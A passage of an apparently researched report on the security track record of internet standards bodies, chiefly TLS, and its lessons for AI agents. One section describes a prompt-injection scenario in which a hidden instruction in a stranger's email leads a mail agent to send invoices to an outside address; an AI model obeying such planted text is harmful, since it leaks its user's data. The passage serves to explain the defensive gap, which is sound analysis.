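# The Track Record of Internet Standards Bodies in Securing New Technologies, and What It Suggests for AI Agents

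## How internet standards bodies work and how to judge them

Internet standards bodies write the technical rules that let computers, programs and websites work together. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which dates from 1986, writes most of the rules for moving data between machines. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes many of the rules for web pages and browsers. Their standards are voluntary. Since the 1990s, these bodies and groups close to them have repeatedly tried to secure technologies that were already widely used or spreading fast, including web traffic, email, phone calls, tracking cookies, internet routing and logins. AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that take actions for a person or organization, are now spreading in the same way. The earlier attempts give some idea of what standards can do for their safety.

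### Why a standard needs many adopters

A protocol is a set of rules by which two programs exchange messages. It specifies what each side may send, in what format, and how the other side responds. A protocol standard is an agreed, published description of those rules. It lets programmers who have never met write a browser and a web server that work together.

*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compares internet protocols with newer ones such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to tools and data. Both kinds have network effects, meaning that each adopter gains more as others adopt. This is a serious problem for security protocols. A server that can prove its identity gains nothing until other machines check the proof, and those machines have little reason to check while few servers offer it. Early adopters must therefore do the work of switching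 before they see the benefit. The older, insecure protocol still works, and everyone has to keep supporting it to reach people who have not upgraded.

Official backing alone does not overcome this. In the 1980s, the International Organization for Standardization and an international telecommunications committee developed a full rival to TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that carries internet traffic. The European Community, national telephone administrations and IBM endorsed the rival, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), but TCP/IP had the users. Bucknall and colleagues recount that by the early 1990s, many of the committees writing OSI were organizing their work by email that ran over TCP/IP.

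### One proposal's path through the IETF

The IETF has no members and reserves no seats for governments. Its best-known motto, "rough consensus and running code", comes from a 1992 speech by the engineer David Clark. Suppose an engineer has designed a better way for two servers to agree on an encryption key. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) sets out the path the design must take. It is a draft restatement of the IETF's rulebook, and the charter of the group behind it, *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*, allows only narrow updates.

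The engineer first posts an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit. It has no standing as a standard and expires if nobody revises it within six months. In the January 2026 version of their text, Salz and Bradner told vendors never to claim compliance with a draft. In its *Snapshot 2025*, the IETF counted 3,274 Internet-Drafts for the year and 208 new RFCs, the numbered documents in which its standards appear. Many of those RFCs began as drafts in earlier years, so the figures do not give a success rate, but the existence of a draft is still very weak evidence that it will become a standard.

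If others take an interest, the engineer can ask for a BoF (short for "birds of a feather"), a session to test whether new work should start. The IETF held five BoFs at its July 2026 meeting in Vienna, alongside more than 100 sessions of existing groups. At least one BoF that year was about AI agents. A successful BoF usually leads to a charter, which lists the documents a new working group will write and so limits what the group may take on. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) approves charters. It consists of the IETF's chair and the Area Directors, who manage fields such as routing. Twelve new working groups started in 2025, and 138 were active at the end of the year.

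The working group adopts the engineer's draft, or a competing one, and revises it on a public mailing list and in meetings. Anyone may take part. The group decides by rough consensus, which means it must address objections but does not need unanimity or a formal vote. The chairs judge when the group has reached consensus, and in a meeting they may ask people to hum for or against an option to get a sense of the room. A few people who still disagree cannot stop a document once the group has dealt with their reasons, but a large majority is not enough to approve it while a sound technical objection remains unanswered.

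Once no open issues remain, the chairs issue a working group last call, a final request on the mailing list for support or objections. The group then recommends the document to its Area Director, and the IESG opens a second last call to the whole IETF and the public. This lasts at least two weeks, or at least four if the document did not come from a working group. The IESG can approve the text, change its intended status or send it back. An approved text becomes an RFC, whose wording never changes, though a later RFC may replace it. TLS 1.3, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, is RFC 8446.

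RFCs labeled "Experimental" or "Informational" are not standards. Those that are standards come in two grades, Proposed Standard and Internet Standard. A Proposed Standard usually needs no working implementation. To become an Internet Standard, a specification must spend at least six months as a Proposed Standard and have two independent implementations that work together and are in widespread use.

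Someone who believes that the group ignored an argument or made a serious technical mistake can appeal first to the chairs, then to the Area Director, then to the full IESG, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board, a senior technical body. They must start the appeal within two months of the decision being made public. *An Unofficial Guide to Participating in the IETF*, from the IETF AIPREF Working Group, warns newcomers that an appeal based on "merely being in the rough" (outside the rough consensus) will probably not succeed. The Internet Society's trustees hear only complaints that the procedures themselves are inadequate.

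The fixed waiting periods for a working group's document total about a month: two weeks as a public draft and two weeks of final last call. The rest of the time goes into writing a sound specification and getting the affected parties to agree on it. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterising the IETF through the lens of RFC deployment* that this time had grown.

### How the W3C differs

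W3C members pay annual fees, which as of April 2026 were 59,500 euros for a large company in France, 7,900 dollars for a US non-profit and 1,905 dollars for a small company in India (W3C, *Membership Fees*). Under W3C's *Process Document* (2023), each member has one seat on an Advisory Committee, which reviews charters and proposed standards. Members' representatives, W3C staff and invited experts sit in the working groups, and only working groups can produce a Recommendation, the W3C's name for a finished standard. A text starts as a Working Draft and then becomes a Candidate Recommendation, which developers try out in code. After review by the Advisory Committee, it can become a Recommendation. In August 2025, the W3C removed an intermediate stage to save administrative steps (W3C, 2025).

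Other W3C documents are easy to mistake for standards. A group publishes a Note for reference, sometimes after giving up on making it a Recommendation. Community Groups, which anyone may join, also publish reports. These groups often develop ideas that a working group later takes up, but their reports are not standards. *Who shapes Web standards?* (Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz, 2025) counted 141 Community Groups and 43 working groups in July 2024, so most W3C groups cannot issue a standard.

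### Who takes part, and who can compel use

By custom, IETF participants speak for themselves and argue on technical merit. Kristol (2001) observed in *HTTP Cookies* that they often work for corporations with a keen interest in the result. In the IETF's 2025 community survey, 53.3% of respondents came from business, 22.2% from academia, 9.2% from civil society and 8.3% from government. Some companies pay people to do IETF work full-time. In *Two decades of IETF affiliations*, Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues (2025) tracked 73,764 participants from 2001 to 2023, but could establish an employer or other affiliation for only about 41% of them. The number of participants fell over that period, while activity stayed about as concentrated among organizations.

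Xavier and colleagues found that 20 of 397 organizations supplied half of all representatives in the W3C groups closed to non-members. Across all the W3C's temporary groups, Google had 693 people, about three times as many as second-placed Microsoft. Headcount shows which organizations can afford to staff many groups, but it is only a rough proxy for influence, because the W3C works by consensus and a single editor or chair may matter more than a dozen silent participants.

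Neither body can make anyone use what it publishes. Salz and Bradner describe the internet itself as running on "voluntary adherence" to open protocols, and a company that deviates from a standard faces no fine from the IETF or the W3C. The power to compel lies with others:

- A browser maker can show a warning on a site that lacks encryption, or refuse to open it.
- A large mailbox provider can reject mail whose sender it cannot verify.
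- A regulator can write a standard into law.
- A purchaser, above all a government, can make a standard a condition of its contracts.

Browser makers and mailbox providers are gatekeepers, companies that others must satisfy to reach users. Their pressure works on websites and mail senders, but it does not protect users from the gatekeepers themselves. When a gatekeeper's own business causes the harm, only a regulator, a large customer or a competitor can press it to change. Government pressure does not always work. The US and European mandates for OSI, for example, faded once TCP/IP had become dominant.

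### Vendor capture

Critics of both bodies worry about vendor capture, in which a company or industry gains enough influence over a standard that the standard serves its interests and harms those of users. The term covers several kinds of conduct, which require different evidence to prove.

A company may write a standard to suit itself by paying the editors and bringing the group a finished design and working code. The group then accepts the company's choices, including those that favor its products or let it keep receiving user data. Evidence of this can be found in the standard's text and in the alternatives the group rejected.

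A company may block a standard. At the IETF, its staff can keep raising objections so that the chairs never find consensus, and at the W3C, a member can file a Formal Objection to a charter or a document. While the standard is blocked, users are left with the old, insecure arrangement, which may suit the company.

A company can also let a standard pass and then ignore it, or leave the group and build its own alternative. Standards are voluntary, so it has every right to do either, and neither is strictly capture. But if the company is large enough to decide the outcome, the effect on users is the same as if it had blocked the standard, so this report counts such conduct as capture too.

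Counts of authors and seats do not establish capture. A company's engineers may write most of a standard because they know the subject best, and users may be better off for it. BTW Media's *Humans not companies until employers pay the time* describes affiliation as "evidence of dependency and opportunity", not proof that anyone obeyed an employer. Showing capture requires identifying a particular decision, a company that gained from it and users who lost. The IETF has an unusual safeguard in how it chooses its leadership. A committee of ten randomly selected participants makes the appointments, with limits on how many of them may share an employer. This does not remove the simpler advantage companies gain from having staff with time to write drafts.

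### Four measures of success

A standard can be technically excellent and unused, or in use everywhere while the harm goes on. Four measures keep these outcomes apart.

1. Time from known problem to standard. The clock starts when someone publicly documents the weakness and stops when a body publishes the first standard meant to fix it. An Internet-Draft does not stop the clock.
2. Time from standard to majority use. This clock stops when more than half of the relevant traffic, sites or users rely on the standard.
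3. The cause of adoption. Candidates include the standard's own merits, a free tool that made it cheap, a gatekeeper's demand, a law or a purchasing rule.
4. The change in harm. The question is whether there was less eavesdropping, fraud or tracking afterwards, and whether the standard had anything to do with it.

The second measure can run to decades. The IETF standardized IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, in 1998, and Bucknall and colleagues put its reach in 2026 at around half of internet users. They attribute the slow adoption to its incompatibility with the older system, which imposed heavy costs on early adopters. The measure also depends on what one counts, since a feature may be present in nearly all software but switched on in very little of it.

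Judgments about what caused a standard's use to grow are less certain than the dates, because they mostly rest on what changed shortly before the growth began, and several things often changed at once. A standard's effect on harm is the hardest to establish. Attackers who are blocked from one method switch to another, so a standard may fix the vulnerability it was written for while total losses keep rising. In many cases, nobody measured the harm before the standard arrived.

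### Securing an agent's messages and making its behavior safe

Much of the security work in these bodies concerns messages. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading them, and authentication proves who or what is sending them. Authorization gives a known party permission to do a particular thing, such as read a calendar but not change it. An AI agent needs all three, but they do not address prompt injection, which is text placed in what an agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. Agents are vulnerable to this because they decide what to do partly by reading text, and much of that text comes from strangers.

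Suppose an agent has permission to read its user's mail and send replies. It connects over an encrypted link, proves its identity to the mail server and opens a message from a stranger. The message contains a hidden instruction to send last month's invoices to an outside address, and the agent follows it. Every message in the exchange was encrypted, came from the party it appeared to come from and stayed within the agent's permissions, so the protocols worked as designed but did not prevent the theft. Narrower authorization, such as allowing replies only to known contacts, would have limited the damage, but the agent would have been just as susceptible to hidden instructions.

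Bucknall and colleagues liken such attacks to phishing, which exploits the user without breaking the protocol. They note, however, that people's susceptibility to scams changes little from year to year, while developers frequently update the models inside agents, and each update may remove old weaknesses or introduce new ones. The risk that remains even when a protocol works as designed is therefore harder to predict for agents than it was for people.

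## Encrypting web traffic: TLS from 1995 to today

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the connection between a browser and any website whose address begins with "https". Without it, anyone who runs part of the network in between, such as a café offering Wi-Fi or an internet provider, can read the pages, copy passwords and alter what arrives. TLS keeps the contents secret, lets each side detect tampering, and lets the browser verify that it has reached the domain in the address bar. It doesn't show that the domain's owner is honest. For most of its history, TLS left the site's name readable in the browser's opening message, and some internet providers use that name to block sites. In March, the IETF (2026) published a standard for encrypting that message.

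### How a connection starts

Before the browser and the server exchange any page data, they run a handshake, a short exchange in which they agree on encryption keys. In TLS 1.3, the current version, the handshake goes roughly as follows.

1. The browser sends the TLS versions and encryption methods it supports. It also picks a secret random number *a* and sends g^a, where *g* is a public value. The arithmetic is of a kind that makes it impractical to work back from g^a to *a*.
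2. The server picks a version and method, chooses its own secret *b* and sends g^b.
3. The browser raises g^b to the power *a*, and the server raises g^a to the power *b*. Both now hold g^ab, which an eavesdropper who saw only g^a and g^b cannot feasibly compute, and they derive their encryption keys from it.
4. The server sends its certificate, a file in which an outside issuer vouches that a particular public key belongs to the domain. It then signs the messages so far with the matching private key, which only the server holds.
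5. The browser checks the certificate and the signature. Each side sends a "Finished" message, a checksum over the handshake that depends on the new keys. If someone altered a message on the way, the checksums will not match and the connection ends.

This way of agreeing on a secret is called Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Because the server uses its long-term key only for signing, and both sides discard *a* and *b*, a thief who steals that key next year cannot decrypt traffic recorded today. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy. Earlier versions of TLS also allowed RSA key exchange, a simpler method without forward secrecy, in which the browser made up a secret and encrypted it with the server's public key. RSA key exchange caused one of the longest-running security problems in TLS, and the IETF argued bitterly over removing it.

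### Three decades of versions

Netscape, which made the leading browser of the mid-1990s, released the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) in 1995. As online shopping grew, the IETF decided in 1996 to standardize a version of it and published the result as TLS 1.0 in 1999. TLS 1.1 followed in 2006 and TLS 1.2 in 2008. Work on TLS 1.3 began in the spring of 2014, and the IETF published it in August 2018. In 2021, the IETF formally retired TLS 1.0 and 1.1.

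Three more documents came out in July 2026. The first, announced in the IETF's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026), revises the text of TLS 1.3 and replaces the TLS 1.2 standard. The second bans RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2. The third, *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026), requires new protocols that use TLS to make version 1.3 the default and allows version 1.2 only as an extra option. One reason is that the IETF is standardizing defenses against future quantum computers only for version 1.3. The rule does not apply to existing protocols or to DTLS, a related protocol whose own version 1.3 is not yet widely available.

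Publishing a new version did not remove the old ones. Servers and browsers usually support several versions at once, and attackers have repeatedly exploited this.

### An attack from 1998 that kept coming back

In 1998, the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher found a way to decrypt a recorded SSL connection that used RSA key exchange, without the server's private key. In this kind of key exchange, the browser pads a secret so that the message starts with two fixed bytes, 00 and 02, and then encrypts it. The server decrypts the message and checks for those bytes, and many servers at the time returned a distinctive error when the bytes were missing. Each response therefore revealed a little about the decrypted text, and Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could recover all of it from enough responses.

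RSA encrypts a message *m* as c = m^e mod N, where *e* and *N* are public. Anyone can multiply the hidden message by a number *s* without knowing *m*, because c · s^e mod N decrypts to m · s mod N. The attacker alters a recorded *c* with one value of *s* after another and sends each result to the server. Most attempts produce the error. When one does not, the attacker knows that m · s mod N starts with 00 02, and therefore lies between 2B and 3B, where B = 2^(8(ℓ−2)) and ℓ is the length of *N* in bytes. Each success rules out most of the remaining candidates for *m*, until only one is left. Bleichenbacher estimated that this takes about a million queries. Later researchers reduced the number to about 10,000 on average against the servers that revealed the most.

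A safer padding method already existed, but the designers of TLS kept the old one for compatibility and told servers to hide padding errors. Under TLS 1.0, a server that finds bad padding must substitute a random secret and continue, so that the handshake fails later in the same way whatever the cause. Researchers found gaps in this advice, and the instructions grew longer with each version. TLS 1.2 gives two alternative procedures, with sub-variants for handling broken older software.

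Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018), in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, tested how well the countermeasure had worked after 19 years. Their scanner sent each server one correct message and four malformed in different ways, then compared the responses. Many servers had standardized their error messages but still responded differently in other ways, such as resetting the connection, letting it time out or sending the same alert twice. Some devices from the manufacturer F5 ended the connection immediately after a malformed message but waited for more data after a correct one. The researchers found vulnerable servers on 27 of the 100 most visited domains, including Facebook and PayPal, and on 2.8% of the top million. The rate was higher among the largest sites because many used F5 equipment, while OpenSSL, the most common TLS software, implemented the countermeasure correctly.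 The team demonstrated the attack by using it to sign a message with Facebook's private key.

That study counted vulnerable servers, not victims, and the researchers used only dummy data. It is still strong evidence against fixing a weak design with instructions to programmers. Several manufacturers had made the same mistake independently, and earlier papers on the attack had not prompted them to test their products. One group of Cisco devices could not be repaired. *The ROBOT Attack*, the researchers' website, reports that Cisco had discontinued the line and would not issue an update, and that the devices supported no key exchange besides the vulnerable one.

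By then, dropping RSA key exchange would have disrupted few connections. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told the team that only about 1% of its connections used the method. The IETF had already left it out of TLS 1.3, but did not forbid it in TLS 1.2 until July 2026, 28 years after Bleichenbacher's paper. *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2* (Aviram, 2026) gives as one reason that variants of the attack "arise every few years".

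### POODLE and the forced downgrade

To agree on a TLS version, the browser states the newest one it supports, and the server answers with the newest one they share. But when browsers introduced TLS 1.2, some older servers disconnected on receiving the unfamiliar version number. Sullivan's *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, a December 2017 post on Cloudflare's blog, explains that browser makers were unwilling to break those sites, so they made browsers try again with TLS 1.1, then TLS 1.0, then SSL 3.0. A browser cannot distinguish a faulty server from an attacker cutting the connection, so anyone on the network path could force two up-to-date machines back to a protocol from the 1990s.

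*This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014), a paper by three Google researchers, describes an attack on SSL 3.0. The protocol often encrypts data in 16-byte blocks and fills the last block with padding, whose final byte gives the padding's length. The server checks that byte but not the rest of the padding. In the attack, a script on an unrelated web page makes the victim's browser send many requests to, say, a webmail site. Each request carries the victim's login cookie, the text that the site uses to recognize a signed-in user. The script adjusts the length of the requests so that the last block is all padding and the first unknown byte of the cookie falls at the end of an earlier block.

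The attacker intercepts each request and replaces its last block with a copy of that earlier block. The server usually rejects the altered request, but about once in 256 tries the copied block decrypts to the right final byte and the server accepts it. The attacker can then calculate the cookie byte, and the script shifts the request by one byte to target the next. Recovering a 16-character cookie takes about 4,000 requests, and anyone who has the cookie can use the account.

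Browser makers responded by removing SSL 3.0, which almost no site needed. Möller and Adam Langley had also proposed a marker for browsers to include when they retry with an older version. A server that supports a newer version can then recognize the retry as a probable attack and refuse it. The marker was optional, and both the browser and the server had to support it. Sullivan reports that more than 10% of surveyed sites still supported SSL 3.0 in late 2017. Firefox stopped retrying with older versions in 2015, and Chrome in 2016, once operators had replaced or repaired most of the faulty servers.

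Several other attacks appeared in the same period. *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (van der Merwe, 2018) describes most of them and the IETF's responses.

| Year | Attack | Weakness | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Vaudenay's padding attack | Servers revealed whether a message's padding was valid | TLS 1.1 hid most of the difference; the Lucky 13 attack exploited the rest in 2013 |
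| 2009 | Renegotiation | An attacker could add a request to the start of a victim's session | Mandatory extension to TLS; the Triple Handshake attack got around it in 2014 |
| 2011 | BEAST | Predictable starting values in TLS 1.0 encryption | TLS 1.1 had already fixed it; many sites switched to the RC4 cipher |
| 2012 | CRIME | Compressed messages leaked their contents through their length | Operators turned compression off |
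| 2013–2015 | RC4 attacks | Statistical patterns in RC4's output | IETF ban on RC4 in 2015 |
| 2015 | FREAK and Logjam | Software still accepted deliberately weak "export" encryption | TLS 1.1 had already dropped it; operators had to disable it |
| 2016 | SLOTH | TLS 1.2 allowed signatures that used the broken MD5 function | TLS 1.3 excludes MD5 |

Several of these weaknesses had been public for years. A researcher noted the flaw behind BEAST in 1995, four years before TLS 1.0 included it, and another described the compression leak ten years before CRIME. Many sites followed the standard response to BEAST and switched to RC4, a cipher that cryptographers had long known had its own problems. Van der Merwe argues that the TLS community repeatedly waited for a working attack before acting. But some of the delay came from operators, who kept running TLS 1.0 after the IETF removed the BEAST flaw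 and the export ciphers in 2006.

### Finding the flaws before release

In a chapter based on joint work with the cryptographer Kenneth Paterson, van der Merwe contrasts two ways of producing a security standard. Up to TLS 1.2, the working group designed and released each version, then patched it after learning of attacks. For TLS 1.3, it published drafts, invited researchers to break them and fixed what they found before release. Academics who had earned their reputations by attacking finished versions could now publish in the same leading conferences by analyzing a draft, and fixing a flaw only meant editing a document. Better analysis tools also helped, since few methods could handle a protocol of this size when TLS 1.2 came out in 2008.

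One such tool is Tamarin, a program that helps prove properties of a protocol. The user describes every step the honest parties may take and lets the attacker read, block, replay and forge messages on the network. Tamarin then searches for a sequence of steps that breaks a stated goal, such as "only the client can authenticate as the client", or for a proof that none exists. *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3* (Cremers, Horvat and colleagues) applied Tamarin to the tenth draft and found that the handshake met its goals. It then added a feature the working group was planning, which let a server ask a client for a certificate after the handshake, and found an attack.

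Suppose Alice connects to a malicious site run by Charlie, who at the same time connects to Bob's server. Alice later resumes her session with Charlie, and Charlie resumes his with Bob, copying the random values from each connection into the other. Charlie asks Bob for something that only Alice may have. Bob requests a signature, and Charlie passes the request to Alice. She signs a summary of her handshake with Charlie, which is identical to the summary of Charlie's handshake with Bob because it leaves out the Finished messages. Bob accepts the signature and believes that Charlie is Alice.

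The eleventh draft added the Finished messages to what the client signs. These differ between the two connections, so the trick should no longer work. Someone had already suggested this change, but the working group had not known that the protocol's security depended on it. Researchers found smaller problems in later drafts. TLS 1.3 introduced a way for clients to save time by sending data in their first message. A team led by Karthikeyan Bhargavan showed how an attacker could replay that data, and the working group added warnings about it. The researchers and the working group met at two workshops in 2016. *It Takes a Village* (2025), a study of formal methods for protocols, counts TLS among the field's success stories.

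The proofs apply to a model of the protocol, so they cannot rule out programming errors like the ones behind ROBOT, and many models leave out timing. They also cover only the situations that someone thought to model. In 2019, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron published an attack on TLS 1.3 for devices that share a secret key in advance, in which an attacker sends a device's messages back to it so that it connects to itself. TLS 1.3 is also more secure because the working group removed RSA key exchange, RC4, compression and renegotiation, which by itself prevented most of the attacks in the table.

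### Why network equipment delayed TLS 1.3

None of this analysis covered the equipment already installed on the internet. By mid-2016 the design was on its fifteenth draft, and tests showed that more than 3% of servers disconnected when a browser offered TLS 1.3, as servers had done with TLS 1.2. Browser makers had only just removed the retries that made POODLE possible and did not want to restore them. David Benjamin, a Google engineer, proposed hiding the new version number. The browser's first message would give its version as TLS 1.2 and list TLS 1.3 in an extension, an optional field that older servers skip. The sixteenth draft adopted this, and most servers handled the new message without disconnecting.

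Then in February 2017, Chrome and Firefox turned on TLS 1.3 for some of their users, and connections failed far more often than expected. The cause was middleboxes, devices between the browser and the server that inspect traffic, which are common in company and mobile networks. Some of them expected every TLS connection to contain certain fields that had been there since SSL 3.0. TLS 1.3 had dropped those fields because they no longer did anything. Sullivan gives the share of connections that succeeded:

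| Test | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome to Gmail, draft 18 | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Firefox to Cloudflare, draft 18 | 97.8% | 96.1% |
| Chrome, disguised version | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| Firefox, disguised version | 98.42% | 98.37% |

A browser maker could not ship an upgrade that broke 6% of connections. The last two rows show the fix, which started from an idea by Kyle Nekritz of Facebook. The working group put the useless fields back so that a TLS 1.3 connection would look like a resumed TLS 1.2 connection to a middlebox. Google and Facebook tested several variants on live traffic for months and arrived at the same set of changes, which went into the twenty-second draft. These changes eliminated almost all of the extra connection failures.

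This episode gave a few large companies great influence over the final text, since only they could test a change on millions of connections. It is hard to call that capture, because the companies and their users both wanted connections that worked, and everyone could see the measurements. The episode did delay deployment. Cloudflare had supported TLS 1.3 on its servers since 2016, but in December 2017 no major browser yet had it on by default.

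Sullivan blames the protocol's history as much as the device makers. Programmers build for the traffic they see, so a field that never changes in practice soon cannot be changed without breaking their software, a problem engineers call ossification. Benjamin's countermeasure, GREASE, has browsers insert random, meaningless values wherever the standard requires servers to tolerate new ones. A server that cannot handle these values fails immediately, while its programmers are still around to fix it, rather than years later when a new version arrives.

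### The banks' request to keep reading their own traffic

In September 2016, with TLS 1.3 nearly finished, Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology policy arm of an association of large US financial companies, wrote to the working group's mailing list to object to the removal of RSA key exchange. Banks encrypt traffic between their own servers, and many also monitor it. With RSA key exchange, a bank could give its monitoring equipment a copy of each server's private key, and the equipment could decrypt a copy of the traffic without touching the original. Forward secrecy makes that impossible, because the server's long-term key can no longer decrypt the traffic.

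The banks had a serious case because they had to detect fraud and intruders, and to trace faults across systems in which one payment may pass through dozens of machines. They could record activity on the servers themselves, but an intruder who controls a server can switch off its logs, while a passive listener on the network is hard to notice or disable. They could also install devices that decrypt and re-encrypt every connection, but this would add delay, expense and new points of failure. Monitoring traffic between their own machines also gave the banks no customer information that they could not get from the machines themselves. *Understanding and Securing TLS* quotes a problem statement that calls such monitoring "ubiquitous and indispensable in some industries" and warns that losing it may slow adoption of TLS 1.3.

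Paterson replied on the list that the group should refuse, since it was trying to build a more secure internet, and that the request had come very late. Others pointed out that banks could keep using TLS 1.2 inside their data centers for years. The deeper objection was that the same protocol runs inside a bank and across the public internet. If the standard included a way for a third party to decrypt traffic, a government could require websites to use it, and visitors would have no way to know.

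In 2017, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, and several co-authors proposed a compromise in an Internet-Draft. The server would use the same Diffie-Hellman secret *b* for many connections and share it with the monitoring equipment. Nothing in the messages would change, so a browser would not normally notice. Critics objected to this, and a second draft, by Russ Housley and Ralph Droms, required the client to agree openly to the monitoring. Opponents doubted that this consent would stay voluntary. At the IETF's London meeting in March 2018, the working group's chairs found no consensus for taking up the work, and the IETF dropped it.

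Supporters of reusable server keys went to another body, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which published a variant of TLS 1.3 with such keys in late 2018 under the name eTLS. The IETF objected to the name, and ETSI changed it to Enterprise Transport Security. The US government's public database of software vulnerabilities lists the protocol because it lacks forward secrecy for each session. No major browser maker adopted it as a separate protocol, but none had to, because an ordinary TLS 1.3 browser can connect to a server that reuses its keys.

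In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a practical guide to monitoring TLS 1.3 inside an organization. It demonstrates several methods, including server keys that the organization replaces regularly and systems that pass the keys of individual sessions to monitoring tools. The banks got much of what they wanted without a change to TLS 1.3. The IETF's refusal kept a decryption feature out of the standard that everyone else uses. Organizations could still monitor their own servers, but those that wanted a decryption feature had to pay to build it.

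### What made encryption common

A secure protocol was available from the 1990s, but for about twenty years most web pages were sent unencrypted. Banks and shops encrypted their payment pages, but the owners of other sites saw little reason to. Certificates usually cost money, had to be installed by hand, and expired after a year or two. In 2010, a browser add-on called Firesheep exploited the lack of encryption to let anyone on an open wireless network take over the social media accounts of people nearby with a click.

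Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate issuer set up by Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others, removed most of the cost when it opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and software on the server obtains them without human help. The issuer gives the server a random value, the server publishes it at an agreed address on its domain, and the issuer checks that it is there. The software repeats this before each certificate expires. The IETF published the underlying protocol, ACME, as a standard in 2019, more than three years after the service opened.

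The pressure to encrypt came from browser makers. In 2014, Google said it would rank encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results. From January 2017, its Chrome browser labelled unencrypted pages "Not secure" in the address bar if they asked for a password or a card number, and from July 2018 it labelled every unencrypted page this way. By Google's figures, the share of Chrome page loads that used encryption rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, depending on the operating system.

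It is hard to tell how much each cause contributed, because free certificates, browser warnings and search rankings all arrived within four years, just after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance had persuaded many large companies to encrypt more. No new version of TLS explains the rise in encryption, since most of it happened before TLS 1.3 appeared. Site owners had long ignored TLS, and they adopted it once certificates were free and visitors could see when a site lacked it.

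### How browser makers came to police certificates

All of this depends on the issuers, or certificate authorities. Each browser accepts certificates from a list of issuers, and any issuer on the list can vouch for any domain. One careless issuer therefore endangers every site, including those that never did business with it.

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's domains. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran, and investigators counted about 300,000 internet addresses that had encountered it. The fraud came to light when Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys Google's sites used, warned a user in Iran. DigiNotar had detected the break-in weeks earlier but had not told the public. The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their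 lists of trusted issuers, which made its certificates worthless, and the company was bankrupt within a month.

Removal is a severe penalty, but it works only if someone notices the false certificate. Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency to make false certificates easier to notice. An issuer submits each new certificate to public logs, which are designed so that their operators cannot alter or delete entries unnoticed. Each log returns a signed receipt, and browsers reject certificates that come without receipts. An issuer can still make a false certificate for a bank, but browsers won't accept it unless it appears in a public log, where the bank can find it.

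Certificate Transparency's official status made almost no difference to its adoption. The IETF published it in 2013 as an Experimental document, not a standard, but Chrome began requiring it for all newly issued certificates in 2018, and Apple did the same later that year. Issuers had no real choice, because a certificate that fails in Chrome or on an iPhone is of little use to a customer.

Browser makers have used the same power for other purposes. Google and Mozilla phased out certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, in 2018 after it repeatedly broke the rules. In 2019, issuers voted down a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate to about 13 months. A few months later, Apple announced that its products would reject longer-lived certificates anyway, and the industry complied. So far, this power has mostly served users, because browser makers earn nothing from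 a careless issuer. But website owners and issuers have little recourse when they think a browser maker is wrong.

### How much traffic is encrypted now

Google reported in October 2025 that the encrypted share of Chrome page loads had hardly changed since 2020, at 95% to 99%. Much of the remaining traffic went to devices on private networks, such as home routers, for which certificates are hard to obtain. Google planned that, from October 2026, Chrome would ask users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site for the first time.

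TLS 1.3 spread quickly for such an important protocol. In SSL Pulse, a regular survey of about 150,000 popular sites, more than half supported it within about four years of publication, and about three quarters did by mid-2025. A few companies, including Cloudflare and the browser makers, could turn it on for a large part of the web at once. In embedded control systems, the computers inside industrial equipment, adoption is "still essentially zero" according to Gutmann (2026), an Internet-Draft that proposes a long-lived version of TLS 1.2. Gutmann gives no measurements, and low adoption of TLS 1.3 helps the case for the proposal. But the claim is plausible, because such equipment stays in service for decades and no browser maker can press its owners to upgrade.

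There is no figure for how far eavesdropping fell, because nobody measured it before encryption became common. The attack that Firesheep made easy no longer works on sites that encrypt every page, and an intelligence agency that records web traffic in bulk can no longer simply read it. Web fraud has continued, because criminals can get a free certificate for a fake bank's domain as easily as anyone else, and an encrypted connection to that site still delivers the victim's password to them.

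## Post-quantum encryption and the dispute over government influence

A large enough quantum computer could break the Diffie-Hellman exchange at the start of a TLS connection. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed how such a machine could calculate *a* from g^a, which would give an eavesdropper the session's keys. As of late 2026, no quantum computer could do this in practice, but an intelligence agency can record encrypted traffic today and keep it until one can. Forward secrecy does not help, because the attacker calculates *a* from the recording instead of stealing it. Anything that must stay secret for decades, such as medical records or diplomatic messages, is therefore already at risk.

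Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum ones. After a public competition lasting several years, NIST published ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on keys, in August 2024. TLS can use ML-KEM alone or together with the older method, an arrangement called hybrid key exchange. The IETF's TLS working group accepted the hybrid fairly easily but argued for more than a year over the standalone version, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wanted.

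### How the two designs work

ML-KEM hides a secret by adding small errors to a calculation. In outline, the browser picks a table of random numbers *A*, a secret list of small numbers *s* and a list of small errors *e*. It sends the server *A* and t = As + e. Anyone could find *s* by ordinary algebra if the errors were left out, but nobody knows an efficient method for finding it when they are included, even on a quantum computer.

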